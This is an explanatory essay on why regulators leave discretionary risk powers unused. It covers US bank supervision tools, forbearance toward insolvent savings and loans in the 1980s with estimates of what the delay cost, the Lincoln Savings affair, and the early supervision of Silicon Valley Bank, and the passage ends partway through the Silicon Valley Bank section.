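# Supervisory inaction and forbearance: why discretionary powers over risk go unused

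## Discretionary risk powers and three ways they go unexercised

A discretionary power is a legal power that an official body may use but has no duty to use. Legislatures create such powers where they expect dangers that they cannot describe in advance. A bank supervisor may order a bank to stop a risky practice. A council of American financial regulators may place an insurer under the central bank's oversight, and under the European Union's AI Act the European Commission may designate an AI model as posing systemic risk. In each case, officials can study a danger, judge it serious and lawfully do nothing. Some critics complain that officials leave these powers unused while dangers grow, and others that officials use them too readily, on thin evidence or for the wrong reasons.

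### Rules, judgement, and the words "may" and "shall"

Much of the evidence comes from banking, where officials both regulate and supervise. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the research, describes regulation as the set of rules under which banks operate, such as how much capital a bank must hold. (Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.) Supervision is the monitoring of individual banks. Examiners read a bank's internal reports, question its managers, judge how well it controls its risks, and press it to fix the weaknesses they find.

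Regulation and supervision rest on different kinds of evidence. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) presents a model in which regulation can depend only on facts that a court could verify, such as balance-sheet figures. In the model, supervision can also depend on things an examiner sees but could not prove to a judge, such as a risk department that nobody in the bank listens to. Supervisors can therefore step in before any loss appears, but they also make mistakes, because the signals they act on are noisy and sometimes point to the wrong remedy.

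Whether officials have a choice usually depends on one verb. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the attorneys who draft bills for the US House of Representatives, explains that "shall" means an action is required and "may" means it is permitted but not required. ("May not" prohibits the action.) American law on bank capital contains both kinds of instruction. A supervisor may issue a directive ordering corrective steps when a bank is undercapitalized, and must issue one when the bank is significantly undercapitalized. An official who holds back has made a choice in the first case but has broken the law in the second.

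### The American supervisory ladder

Between a private score and the closure of a bank, American supervisors have a series of measures of rising severity.

Examiners begin by scoring a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components whose initials spell CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall score, which is a judgement rather than an average of the six. Ratings are confidential, and according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, a bank in satisfactory condition generally gets a new one every 12 to 18 months. A rating does not require a bank to do anything in particular, but a poor one can stop it from entering new lines of business or buying a competitor. Eisenbach and colleagues found that Federal Reserve supervisors also put 70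 to 140 percent more effort into banks rated 3, 4 or 5.

The next tool is the supervisory finding, a written demand that the bank fix a problem. American agencies call it a "matter requiring attention", and the Federal Reserve calls urgent ones "matters requiring immediate attention". At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 1,007 findings outstanding at community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets) and 121 at the eight largest American banks.

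The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, raised the threshold for examiners' findings in 2026. Under their joint rule, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarizes, examiners may write a finding only if a bank has actually violated a banking law, or has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to cost the deposit insurance fund money. The rule took effect on November 2, Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reported. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer only a "supervisory observation", and the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for its own staff, bars them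 from demanding a plan in response or tracking what the bank does about it. The Federal Reserve, the third federal bank supervisor, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). It last updated that guidance, the *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), on September 24.

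If a bank leaves a finding uncorrected, supervisors can take enforcement action, which is more severe than a finding. According to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), they usually start with an informal agreement, typically a memorandum of understanding between the agency and the bank's board. The agreement is neither public nor legally binding, but if the board ignores it, the agency has a strong argument for harsher action.

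The main formal action is the cease-and-desist order. It is public, the agency can enforce it in federal court, and a bank that violates it risks fines. An order also takes more evidence than a finding. The agency can make a finding if harm could reasonably be expected, but to treat a practice as "unsafe or unsound", the usual ground for an order, it must think harm is likely. If the bank's board refuses to sign the order, the agency has to file charges and go through a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the bank can then appeal to a federal court.

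The most severe power is closure. The OCC may put a bank into receivership, in which an official receiver takes it over and sells it or winds it up. It may do so if, for example, the bank's tangible equity capital (a strict measure of the owners' stake) has fallen to 2 percent or less, or the bank has willfully violated a cease-and-desist order.

The OCC reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time, and it says it moves faster against large or complex banks. But its general policy is to let the bank fix the problem first, and to use the "least degree of OCC intervention" that will reasonably correct it. When an examination shows that enforcement is warranted, the agency aims to present a proposed action to the bank within 180 days of the examination's start. Some delay is therefore official policy, so slowness alone is weak evidence that supervisors have failed.

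### Designation by number and by judgement

The ladder applies to firms that already have a supervisor. Designation is an official decision that puts a named firm, product or model under extra obligations. Officials can make it in two ways.

One way to decide which firms get heavier oversight is to apply a numeric threshold. The Federal Reserve sorts American banks largely by assets, into those with less than $10 billion, those with $10 billion to $100 billion, and those with $100 billion or more. A bank that grows from $99 billion to $101 billion moves into a program with heavier oversight, and nobody has to argue that it has become dangerous. Thresholds are easy to check, but banks can easily stay just below them, and an asset threshold misses a small firm that many others depend on.

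The other is to judge each firm on its own facts. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can extend Federal Reserve supervision to financial companies that are not banks. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a vote of at least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chairperson, and a determination that distress at the company, or the nature of its business, "could pose a threat" to American financial stability. Under the Council's own rule, *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial companies* in the eCFR, the Council "may determine" that a company shall come under supervision. The duties are compulsory once the Council has made that determination, but nothing in that sentence requires it to make one.

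### Forbearance, failure to escalate, non-use

Officials who know of a danger can fail to act on it in three ways, and people often call all three forbearance.

Forbearance in the strict sense means that a supervisor knowingly relaxes a rule, or doesn't enforce it, for a firm that breaches it. Suppose the law requires banks to hold capital worth at least 4 percent of their assets, and a savings bank reports 1 percent. The supervisor knows this but expects property prices to recover, so it lets the bank stay open and keep lending. American supervisors did this on a very large scale with insolvent savings and loan associations in the 1980s.

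Supervisors can fail to escalate when a firm has broken no hard rule. A regional bank might meet every capital requirement but have no workable plan for a sudden rush of withdrawals. Examiners write a finding. A year later the plan is no better, so they write another, and the year after that a third. Their files would show plenty of activity, but they never move to a stronger measure. This is the main charge against the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

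Non-use means that officials rarely or never exercise a power they have in law. In a hypothetical case, a council may designate payment companies, and its staff report that one company processes a third of the country's card payments and could not be replaced within a month. The council discusses the report at two meetings but never votes. Twelve years after the law passed, it has designated no companies. The payment company has violated nothing, and no supervisor has begun to escalate enforcement measures against it.

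Leaving a power unused is not necessarily a failure, because officials may have dealt with the danger by other means. The OCC, for example, rarely issues capital directives, which are orders that deal only with a shortage of capital. Most banks that are short of capital have other problems too, so the agency uses a different formal order that covers everything.

All three differ from failing to see the problem. If a bank's managers forge loan records and the examiners believe them, the examiners have not held back, because they never had a decision to make. Better data or more skilled examiners might help there but would do little for the council that read its staff's report and did not vote. The practical test is whether the agency's own papers from the time record the danger, though this is imperfect because an agency can also decide not to look, by sending fewer examiners or asking fewer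 questions. A collapse also does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Eisenbach and colleagues show in their model that an outsider who sees only that a bank defaulted cannot readily tell whether misconduct, a supervisory mistake or ordinary business risk was the more likely cause.

### Two errors, and what happens when nobody acts

An official deciding whether to use a power can go wrong in two ways. A missed risk is a failure to act on a real danger, and a needless action is a response to a danger that was not real. Both terms describe outcomes, not whether the official behaved badly. A supervisor with good evidence may restrict a bank that would have been fine, which is a needless action but not an abuse. Overreach means using a power without enough evidence, beyond its purpose or for an improper end. Its counterpart, inaction bias, is a tendency to act later or less often than the evidence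 and the stakes justify, and one missed risk is not enough to establish it.

Drug regulation has well-known examples of both errors. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) give the painkiller Vioxx as an example of a missed risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial in which patients taking it had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of the control group. In a disputed memorandum, an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to the use of Vioxx in place of similar drugs. Critics of the FDA cite beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late, as an example of the opposite error. One critic estimated that the late introduction of a single beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting warn that the estimate came without a rigorous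 statistical method and that they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it.

The legal default, meaning what happens if officials do nothing, determines which of these errors a passive agency commits. Under section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the Social Security Administration's text of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. If the FDA never decides, even a good drug stays off the market. By contrast, if the Financial Stability Oversight Council never votes to designate a dangerous company, the company carries on without the extra duties.

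The lawyer and engineer Peter Huber set out the consequences of this difference early on, in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). He contrasted "screening" agencies such as the FDA, which firms must ask for permission, with "standard-setting" agencies such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which must go to firms with demands.

The default determines who bears the burden of proof. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could impose a standard. The FDA, by contrast, can reject a food additive because the maker has not proved it safe. The default also determines whether a firm gains or loses from delay. An applicant for a licence loses money every month the agency hesitates, so it has a strong reason to push for a decision. A firm awaiting a new standard saves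 money every month and may hire lawyers to prolong the wait. Huber complained that screening makes government too strict with new technology, but his analysis applies equally to concerns that the opposite default makes it too lax.

Which mistake counts as a Type I error depends on the agency's default. Carpenter and Ting use the term for a wrongful departure from that default. In drug approval, that means letting a bad drug through, which is a missed risk. In their example of a family services agency, it means breaking up a healthy family, which is a needless action. An essay from the Hoover Institution adds that both types of error harm the public but have very different personal consequences for a drug regulator. If officials fear blame more for acting than for failing to act, the same cautious person will restrict too much at a drug agency and too little on a designation council.

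Defaults can also change over the life of one product. Before approval, a drug stays off the market until the FDA acts. Afterwards it stays on sale until somebody withdraws it, as the manufacturer did with Vioxx. Nearly all powers in bank supervision and designation resemble the period after approval, because the firm is already operating and an official has to start something to change that. This is a reason to expect missed risks to outnumber needless actions, but the structure of a law is not evidence of how officials have used it. The remaining questions are whether officials have more often left these powers unused or abused them, and what led them to act well when they did.

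## Forbearance: insolvent savings and loans kept open in the 1980s

During the American savings and loan crisis, officials let hundreds of savings and loan associations stay open, some for years, despite knowing they were insolvent. These firms, also called thrifts, took deposits from households and lent the money out as home mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised them and ran their deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). Dealing with the failed thrifts cost about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. The share of that cost caused by the delay is harder to establish, and economists have disagreed about it.

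### Long mortgages and short deposits

A typical thrift held mortgages that paid a fixed rate for decades and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice. Suppose it holds $100 of mortgages at 8 percent and owes depositors $95 at 5.5 percent. It collects $8 a year, pays depositors about $5.20, and has about $2.80 left for salaries and profit. If market rates rise until deposits cost 11 percent, the thrift still collects $8 but pays depositors about $10.50. It loses about $2.50 a year before paying staff, so its $5 of capital is gone within two years.

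At market prices the thrift is insolvent sooner than that, because nobody who can earn 12 percent elsewhere will pay 100 for a loan that yields 8. But thrifts kept mortgages on their books at the original value, so a thrift could report capital that it would have lost if it had sold its loans.

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve committed to reducing inflation, and short-term interest rates climbed. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.30 percent in May 1981 (Thomson 1993, *The Cost of Buying Time*). Legal ceilings on deposit rates had kept thrifts from paying market rates, so depositors took their money elsewhere. Congress began phasing out the ceilings in 1980, after which thrifts could keep their deposits only by paying more than their old mortgages earned. The industry made $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital,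 which excludes intangible assets such as goodwill, fell from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with assets of $220 billion were insolvent on that measure.

### How the Bank Board kept thrifts open

The Board's simplest step was to lower its capital requirement, from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. Two older rules reduced the real requirement further. A thrift could calculate the requirement on its average deposits over five years, which favored fast growers, and a thrift less than 20 years old could hold less than 3 percent. The FDIC notes that a new thrift whose owners put in $2 million could hold $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

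The Board also changed what counted as capital. From September 1981, a thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and carry the unrecognized part as an asset. From late 1982, it could also count a rise in the market value of its own offices as capital.

Supervisory goodwill had the largest effect of these accounting changes. When a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one, someone had to cover the gap between the failed thrift's assets and its debts, and FSLIC did not want to pay for all of it. In an example from the FDIC, the failed thrift holds a $100,000 loan at 8 percent that is worth only $80,000 at current rates, and it owes depositors $100,000. The buyer recorded the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill, and the Board let it count toward capital.

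This accounting also produced profits. The borrower still owed the full $100,000, so the buyer could book the $20,000 discount as income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years, or $2,000 a year in equal installments. Before mid-1982, the buyer had to write off the goodwill as an expense over the same ten years, which canceled out that income. From July 1982 it could take up to 40 years, which cut the expense to $500 a year. The buyer could therefore report an extra $1,500 a year for a decade because it had bought an insolvent firm.

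Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, two-thirds of the industry's regulatory capital. The goodwill also made later enforcement harder, because the Board could act only when a thrift was short of regulatory capital, and the goodwill hid the shortage. In 1989 Congress ordered thrifts to phase out counting goodwill as regulatory capital. Thrifts that had relied on the old treatment sued the government, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for three of them.

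In 1982, Congress authorized net worth certificates, which a thrift short of capital could issue to FSLIC in exchange for a promissory note. The thrift counted the certificate as capital, although nobody had put in any cash. The amounts were small, but the certificates let a thrift reach the required minimum and so avoid a takeover.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, measured the combined effect in *Thrift Industry* (1987). It covers the 222 thrifts that were insolvent in December 1982 under generally accepted accounting principles, the ordinary standards for American companies. The number is lower than 415 because those standards count goodwill as an asset. Together, these thrifts had capital of 1.18 percent of assets under the Board's rules, minus 3.37 percent under ordinary accounting, and minus 7.48 percent under ordinary accounting without goodwill.

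Finally, regulators left insolvent thrifts open. They merged or liquidated 213 failed thrifts in 1982, 70 in 1983 and 39 in 1984, while the number still operating despite being insolvent under ordinary accounting nearly doubled, from 222 to 434. From 1985 the Board installed new managers at some of the worst thrifts, but these generally stayed insolvent and unprofitable. In February 1987 it made the practice explicit, announcing that it was unlikely to enforce the 3 percent minimum against well-run thrifts in depressed regions as long as their capital stayed above 0.5 percent.

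### An insurer that could not pay

To close an insolvent thrift, FSLIC had to pay whatever the thrift's assets did not cover. A national commission later estimated that closing the thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982 would have cost about $25 billion in early 1983, assuming their debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. FSLIC had $6.3 billion in reserves. Edward Kane, an economist and early critic of the policy, put the losses embedded in the whole fund at more than $100 billion as early as 1982, counting mortgages at market value.

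Only Congress and the president could provide more money, and neither wanted to. A cabinet council under Treasury Secretary Donald Regan opposed any cash spending on the problem, and the Treasury and the White House budget office urged the Board to use notes and other measures that did not immediately add to the federal deficit. The industry fought attempts in 1986 and 1987 to refill the fund. The industry and lawmakers from states with troubled thrifts favored forbearance, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Outlook Grim for Recovery of 445 Ailing S&Ls*.

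By 1987, GAO doubted that forbearance was still a choice. Its auditors' preliminary finding was that FSLIC's debts exceeded its assets by $3 billion to $7 billion, and the fund had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities to back about $900 billion of deposits. GAO warned that the 445 thrifts then insolvent were losing more than $5 billion a year, and that action was urgent but FSLIC could not pay for it.

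The Board was also short of staff. In 1984 it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, compared with $30,764 at the OCC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. It generally had five enforcement lawyers, who pursued only the strongest cases and compromised on the terms of orders. Examiners reported to Washington, while the officials who could act on their findings worked for regional Home Loan Banks, which were owned by the thrifts they supervised.

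### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

Keeping an insolvent thrift open changes which investments its owners want to make. Suppose a thrift has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If the insurer closes it today, the insurer pays 5 and the owners get nothing. Now suppose the thrift stays open and can make an investment with an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 25.

| | Assets afterwards | Owners' share | Insurer's cost |
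|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Investment succeeds | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| Investment fails | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 90 | 5 | 15 |

The investment loses 5 on average. But the owners keep the gain if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, so they expect to gain 5. The insurer's expected loss triples, from 5 to 15. Half of that extra 10 goes to the owners, and the other half is wealth the investment destroys.

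Owners with enough capital at stake would turn the investment down. If the same thrift had assets of 130, its owners would have 30 of their own money in it, and the investment would leave them with either 45 or 5, an average of 25. Depositors would normally discipline a reckless thrift by withdrawing their money, but insured depositors have no reason to. The 1980 law that began lifting the caps on deposit interest rates also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account.

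Federal laws in 1980 and 1982 gave thrifts plenty of chances to take such risks. They let thrifts lend far more to property developers, up to 100 percent of a project's appraised value, and some states went further. Total thrift assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years by paying depositors above-market rates. It failed in March 1984.

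Construction loans were especially attractive because a thrift could report income from them before the borrower had paid anything. In an FDIC example, a developer needs $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest plus a $40,000 fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the $280,000 of interest and fees out of the loan. A thrift that kept making such loans could look profitable while its older ones were going bad.

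GAO officials testified in 1987 that many thrifts had tried to recover their lost capital through high-risk investments. But the economists George Benston and Mike Carhill used thrifts' own financial reports to argue that many troubled thrifts had chosen not to take excessive risks. Thomson cites an estimate that fraud accounted for only about 10 percent of the cost of closing failed thrifts.

The Board did not close these firms because FSLIC's fund was empty, but it could still have limited their growth, which requires no payout. After Empire failed, the Board stopped undercapitalized thrifts from growing by more than the interest they credited on existing deposits, and required others to get permission to grow by more than 25 percent a year. Industry growth fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985. If the Board had set the same limits in 1982, insolvent thrifts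 would have had much less new money to gamble with.

### Lincoln Savings and the five senators

The Board met strong resistance when it tried to tighten control. Thrift owners and property developers persuaded key members of Congress that its supervisors were "heavy-handed" and even "Gestapo-like". Lincoln Savings, of Irvine, California, became the best-known case.

Lincoln had been a slow-growing lender with almost half its assets in home loans. American Continental, an Arizona property company run by Charles Keating, bought it in February 1984 for $51 million. Under Keating, Lincoln put its depositors' money into land, shares and high-risk bonds, and its assets grew from $1.1 billion to $5.5 billion in about five years. In January 1985 the Board limited thrifts' direct investments (property or shares bought instead of making loans) to 10 percent of assets unless it approved more. By the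 end of 1986 its examiners had found that Lincoln was about $600 million over the limit and had $135 million of unreported losses.

Keating had given or raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five senators: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. In April 1987 four of them met the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, to ask about its treatment of Lincoln. A week later all five met the San Francisco officials handling the examination. The officials said they were about to refer Lincoln to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

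In May 1987 the San Francisco office recommended that the government seize Lincoln. Gray's term ended the next month without a decision. His successor, Danny Wall, took the case away from San Francisco, and in May 1988 the Board signed an agreement with Lincoln that left Keating's company in control. American Continental filed for bankruptcy in April 1989, and the government seized Lincoln the following day, almost two years after the recommendation. The failure cost the government about $3.4 billion. About 23,000 people had bought American Continental's bonds, many at Lincoln's own branches, and many lost their savings.

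The senators had no power to stop a seizure, and the Board itself decided to hold back, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay the senators caused. But the San Francisco officials had documented the danger at Lincoln and asked for the strongest measure available, so the delay was not due to supervisors failing to see the problem. The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston in 1991. It found that DeConcini and Riegle had appeared to act improperly, and it criticized Glenn and McCain only for poor judgment.

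### Did falling rates cure the industry?

Officials had a serious argument for waiting. High interest rates had caused the insolvencies, and rates tend to move in cycles. If rates fell, old mortgages would regain their value, deposits would become cheaper, and the government would have avoided closing hundreds of firms over what many officials saw as paper losses. GAO thought the decision to wait in the early 1980s was "not unreasonable" given the cause of the insolvencies.

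Interest rates fell from 1982 onward. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1986), an earlier report on the cost of delay, found that the decline had steadily raised the market value of thrifts' portfolios. But a thrift loses more from a rise in rates than it gains from an equal fall, because homeowners keep their old low-rate mortgages when rates rise and many refinance when rates fall.

For its 1987 report, GAO followed the 222 thrifts that had been insolvent at the end of 1982. By September 1986, after four years of falling interest rates and economic recovery, 65 had positive capital again, 80 were still insolvent, and 77 had disappeared through merger, liquidation or reorganization. Only 25 had fully recovered, which GAO defined as being profitable and having capital above 3 percent of assets. The 916 thrifts that had been weak but solvent did better, with 255 recovering fully and 186 becoming insolvent.

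By the mid-1980s the problem had changed. Bank Board officials told GAO that virtually all the remaining troubled thrifts suffered from bad loans and investments, which lower interest rates would not repair. GAO judged that such assets were at least as likely to get worse as to get better. The original argument for forbearance, even if sound in 1982, therefore no longer held, yet forbearance continued. GAO had warned in an earlier report that keeping 367 insolvent thrifts open from the end of 1985 to the end of 1987 could cost FSLIC more than $1.4 billion if interest rates did not change.

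To judge whether waiting saved money, economists had to compare the money lost on the failures with the cost of acting earlier. Counting recoveries was not enough. In the worked example above, half of all thrifts recover completely, yet the insurer still loses three times as much as it would have by closing them all immediately.

### What waiting cost

In 1991, the Congressional Budget Office made one of the first estimates of how much the delay in closing insolvent thrifts had cost. Its economist Philip Bartholomew examined 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed, or expected to close, between 1980 and 1991. He compared the actual cost of each with what it would have cost to close the thrift when its tangible capital first ran out. He concluded that prompt closure could have saved as much as $66 billion in 1990 dollars.

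Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, point out that this design has a selection bias. Bartholomew studied only failures, so his figures leave out every insolvent thrift that the Board kept open and that later recovered. A fair test has to start with all the thrifts that officials might have closed, whether or not they survived.

DeGennaro and Thomson built such a test in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (1992). They began with the 996 thrifts that failed to meet their capital standards on December 31, 1979, nearly a quarter of those that FSLIC insured. They dropped 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992. To estimate the cost of closing them promptly, they revalued each thrift's loans and deposits at the market rates of December 1979 and added legal and administrative costs of 0.5 percent of assets. The total came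 to $8.36 billion.

By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of these thrifts as independent firms, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. The economists converted this to its 1980 equivalent, because the government could have earned interest on the money until it was spent. The result was $20.3 billion, still $12 billion more than the cost of closing all 952 in 1980. A 1996 version of the study followed closures through August 1994 and estimated the excess at more than $16 billion in 1979 dollars, for the 372 thrifts that had by then closed as independent firms.

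These estimates leave out much of the cost of waiting. Another 103 thrifts from the 1992 sample merged into firms outside it that later failed, at a cost of $30.6 billion, and the economists attributed none of that to forbearance. But their allowance for the expense of closing so many firms at once looks low. Kane and Yu cite a study of bank failures that put such costs at 10 percent of assets. The sample held about $140 billion in assets, so that rate would raise the cost of prompt closure to roughly $21.6 billion and eliminate the 1992 study's $12 billion excess. Thomson objected that the true figure for banks was about 3.5 percent, which would put the cost of prompt closure at about $12.5 billion and leave waiting clearly more expensive.

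Even on the lowest of these figures, FSLIC would have needed $8.36 billion to close the insolvent institutions promptly, more than the $6.5 billion it had in reserves at the end of 1980. Acting early would have been cheaper, but the Board would still have had to ask Congress for money.

Kane and Yu studied the later years of the crisis, from 1985 to 1989. Benston and Carhill had studied the same years and concluded that forbearance had turned out well for taxpayers. Lawrence White, a former member of the Bank Board, had argued that by 1986 it was too late for FSLIC to reduce its losses by much. Kane and Yu estimated the market value of every insured thrift at the end of each year, and what it would have cost to deal with all the insolvent ones then. Their benchmark was an insurer that steps in as soon as a thrift's market value reaches zero, much as Congress required in principle in its 1991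 law on prompt corrective action.

At the end of 1985, 1,073 thrifts were insolvent at market value, with a combined shortfall of $31.8 billion. By the end of 1988 the number had fallen to 705, but the shortfall had grown to $50.7 billion. Still, 367 of the 1,194 thrifts insolvent at the end of 1986 were solvent a year later. In two of the four years tested, a one-year delay would have reduced the cost of closure, before counting the losses of newly insolvent thrifts. But officials seldom ended forbearance after such gains. The average thrift that regulators closed in 1980 had been insolvent for about five months, compared with 42 months for the average thrift closed in 1988.

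Kane and Yu also argue that taxpayers were entitled to a return on these bets. By keeping an insolvent thrift open, FSLIC was in effect supplying the capital that its owners no longer had. A private insurer would have demanded shares, and with them part of any recovery, but FSLIC mostly let the owners keep it. Kane and Yu charge the thrifts a 20 percent annual return on this support, which adds $40 billion to the cost by 1989. This charge is forgone income rather than government spending, and a lower rate would shrink it. Even without it, they estimate that the cost of clearing the remaining insolvent thrifts rose from $83.7 billion at the end of 1985 to $87.4 billion at the end of 1989, although FSLIC had by then spent more than $40 billion on closures. Both estimates assume disposal costs of 9 percent of assets.

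One explanation for the policy is that it was an "agency cost", a loss that arises because people acting for someone else have interests of their own. On this view, generous accounting protected officials' reputations by sparing them from recording the losses that had already drained the insurance fund (FSLIC). Official estimates did lag far behind the losses. In early 1987 the Bank Board put the cost of its known problem cases at $23.5 billion. Two years later, GAO's *Solutions to Thrift Problems* estimated that FSLIC would need at least $85 billion beyond the funding it already expected.

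All the estimates of the cost of delay are well below the $160 billion total, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DeGennaro and Thomson | Extra cost of delay on 361 thrifts closed by July 1992, less the cost of prompt closure for all 952 | $12 billion, in 1980 value |
| The same study's 1996 version | Extra cost of delay, counting 372 thrifts closed by August 1994 | More than $16 billion, in 1979 dollars |
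| Congressional Budget Office | Extra cost of delay on 1,130 failed thrifts | Up to $66 billion, in 1990 dollars |
| Kane and Yu | Shortfall at all market-insolvent thrifts, at each year's end from 1985 to 1989 | $32 billion to $51 billion |
| FDIC | Full cost of resolving the crisis | About $160 billion |

The $160 billion total includes losses that thrifts had already suffered before anyone chose to delay closing them, and the government would have paid for those even if it had closed every insolvent thrift at once. It also includes the cost of thrifts that met their capital standards in 1979, and of some of the nearly 500 that opened between 1980 and 1986. The total adds up payments made over many years without converting them to 1980 values. Dividing one of the smaller figures by $160 billion therefore does not give forbearance's share.

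The total also excludes harm outside the insurance fund. Insolvent thrifts offered high rates to attract deposits, and their competitors had to follow. In Texas, even sound banks and thrifts paid about half a percentage point more than elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the crisis cost $200 billion in lost output between 1981 and 1990, in 1990 dollars, though that figure covers the whole crisis, not just the delay.

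The studies also cannot separate the effects of waiting from the effects of what regulators allowed thrifts to do while they waited. Mutual savings banks, which the FDIC insured, offer a rough comparison. They also held old mortgages when rates rose, and the FDIC also practiced forbearance, using net worth certificates more extensively than FSLIC did. But the FDIC had the money to close the worst of them, and it restricted the growth of the rest. Some failed anyway, but the FDIC, judging its own record, said their cost "pales in comparison" with that of the thrifts. The national commission agreed that the FDIC's forbearance had worked better, and its reasons included limits on growth and less use of accounting devices.

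## Failure to escalate: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed on March 10, 2023, about three times as many as its peers, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review. Unlike the thrifts whose capital shortfalls supervisors had overlooked, the bank had a satisfactory rating for capital. Its supervisors had criticized it for years before they began an enforcement action in August 2022, and that action was still a draft when depositors ran.

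Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led that review and published it seven weeks after the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen supervisory documents with it, most of a kind normally kept confidential. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review. In its *Preface* (2023), they cautioned that they had the benefit of hindsight and that more time might have led them to different conclusions.

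### Uninsured deposits and long bonds

The bank served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds that financed them. When investment in start-ups boomed, its clients deposited the money they raised, and its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Federal insurance covers only $250,000 per customer, and by the end of 2022 about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Unlike the thrifts' insured depositors, who had little reason to leave a failing firm, these customers stood to lose money if the bank failed before they withdrew it.

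The bank put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. Its holdings grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Like the thrifts, it had long-term assets and depositors who could withdraw their money at any time, and it kept most of its bonds on the books at cost. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent loses about a quarter of its market value if rates rise to 4.5 percent, but for bonds recorded at cost, the loss would appear in the bank's accounts only if it had to sell them.

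Interest rates rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent that December. Start-ups were raising less money and drawing down their deposits. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, and by May the FDIC estimated the loss to its insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

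### Satisfactory ratings until 2021

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, under authority delegated by the Board of Governors, supervised Silicon Valley Bank together with the California regulator. Until 2021 the bank was in the Federal Reserve's portfolio of regional banks, which have $10 billion to $100 billion in assets.

In those years, examiners were more critical of the bank in their letters than in their ratings. In March 2019 they told the bank that it needed "significant efforts" to bring its risk management into line with supervisory guidance. In April 2020 they wrote that its risk-control staff lacked authority, tools and resources. Both times they rated management 2, or satisfactory, and liquidity 1, or strong.

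In May 2021 supervisors wrote that managers had been reactive in identifying some risks, and their letter included two findings about lending controls. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concluded that supervisors could have lowered the management rating to 3. They kept it at 2 because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused any losses. The following month the Federal Reserve let the parent company buy Boston Private, a financial firm with $10.5 billion in assets, which a rating of 3 could have prevented.

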